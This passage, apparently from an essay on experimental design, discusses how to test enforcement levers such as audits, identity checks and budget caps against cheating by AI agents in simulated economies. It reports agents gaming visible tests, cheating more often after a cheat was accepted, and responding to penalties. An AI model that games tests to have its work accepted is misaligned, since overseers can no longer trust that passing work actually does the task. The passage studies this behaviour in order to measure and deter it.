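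If 480 runs are too many, the experimenter can run only the eight combinations in which an even number of levers is on. This halves the number of runs and still gives a usable estimate of each lever's average effect, provided that three-way interactions are small. But the experimenter can no longer distinguish some interactions between pairs of levers. For instance, an interaction between audits and identity checks would look exactly like one between budget caps and the circuit breaker.

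### What the agents know and what they can change

In Vaid's experiments, controlling for the wording of the instructions changed the conclusion about whether teamwork caused cheating. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, while agents in teams cheated 33% of the time in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. A later experiment traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests was accepted. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

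Wording does not always matter this much. Anthropic's game-building swarms did about equally badly under three quite different prompts. But an experimenter cannot know in advance which sentences will matter, so all 480 runs in the design include a notice with the same layout and length. The notice gives the status, detection rate and penalty of each of the four levers, without advice or encouragement. The agents still learn which levers are in force, because a penalty can deter them only if they know about it. In the simulated town, identical wording in the two punishment conditions would have shown whether the signed records themselves reduced crime.

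Agents must also be able to respond. In this design, they see their fines, keep notes between rounds, and can split purchases or change partners. Penalties are high enough to meet Becker's condition. With such agents and penalties, SWARM's audit experiment would have tested deterrence.

Agents have to have the same amount of memory in every run, because memory can affect how often they cheat. In Vaid's experiments, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A platform that restarts its agents often may therefore need less enforcement than one whose agents run for weeks.

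Experimenters should run simulations long enough for slow effects to appear and report results for the early and late rounds separately. In the town's economy, the agents' wealth ranking barely changed in two weeks (a rank correlation of 0.964 with the starting order). In the single 26-week run, the correlation fell to 0.752. An experimenter who tested a lever against inequality for only two weeks might wrongly conclude that nothing could shift the distribution.

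### One ranking per population

The 480 runs produce three rankings, each with a measure of its uncertainty. The experimenter can calculate this measure by recalculating the ranking several thousand times, each time using ten seeds drawn at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed. If audits come first in 95% of the draws for population A and in 40% for population B, an operator can rely much more on the ranking for A than on the one for B.

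A claim that a lever's effect differs between two populations needs its own test. Suppose audits prevent 20 units of harm in population A and 12 in population B, each with a standard error of 4. Both effects are clearly above zero, but if the two estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 5.7, so the gap of 8 could easily be due to chance.

Averaging the three populations would make the ranking look more certain and could hide what an operator most needs to know. In Chupilkin's experiment, the average hides this from an operator with Gemini agents.
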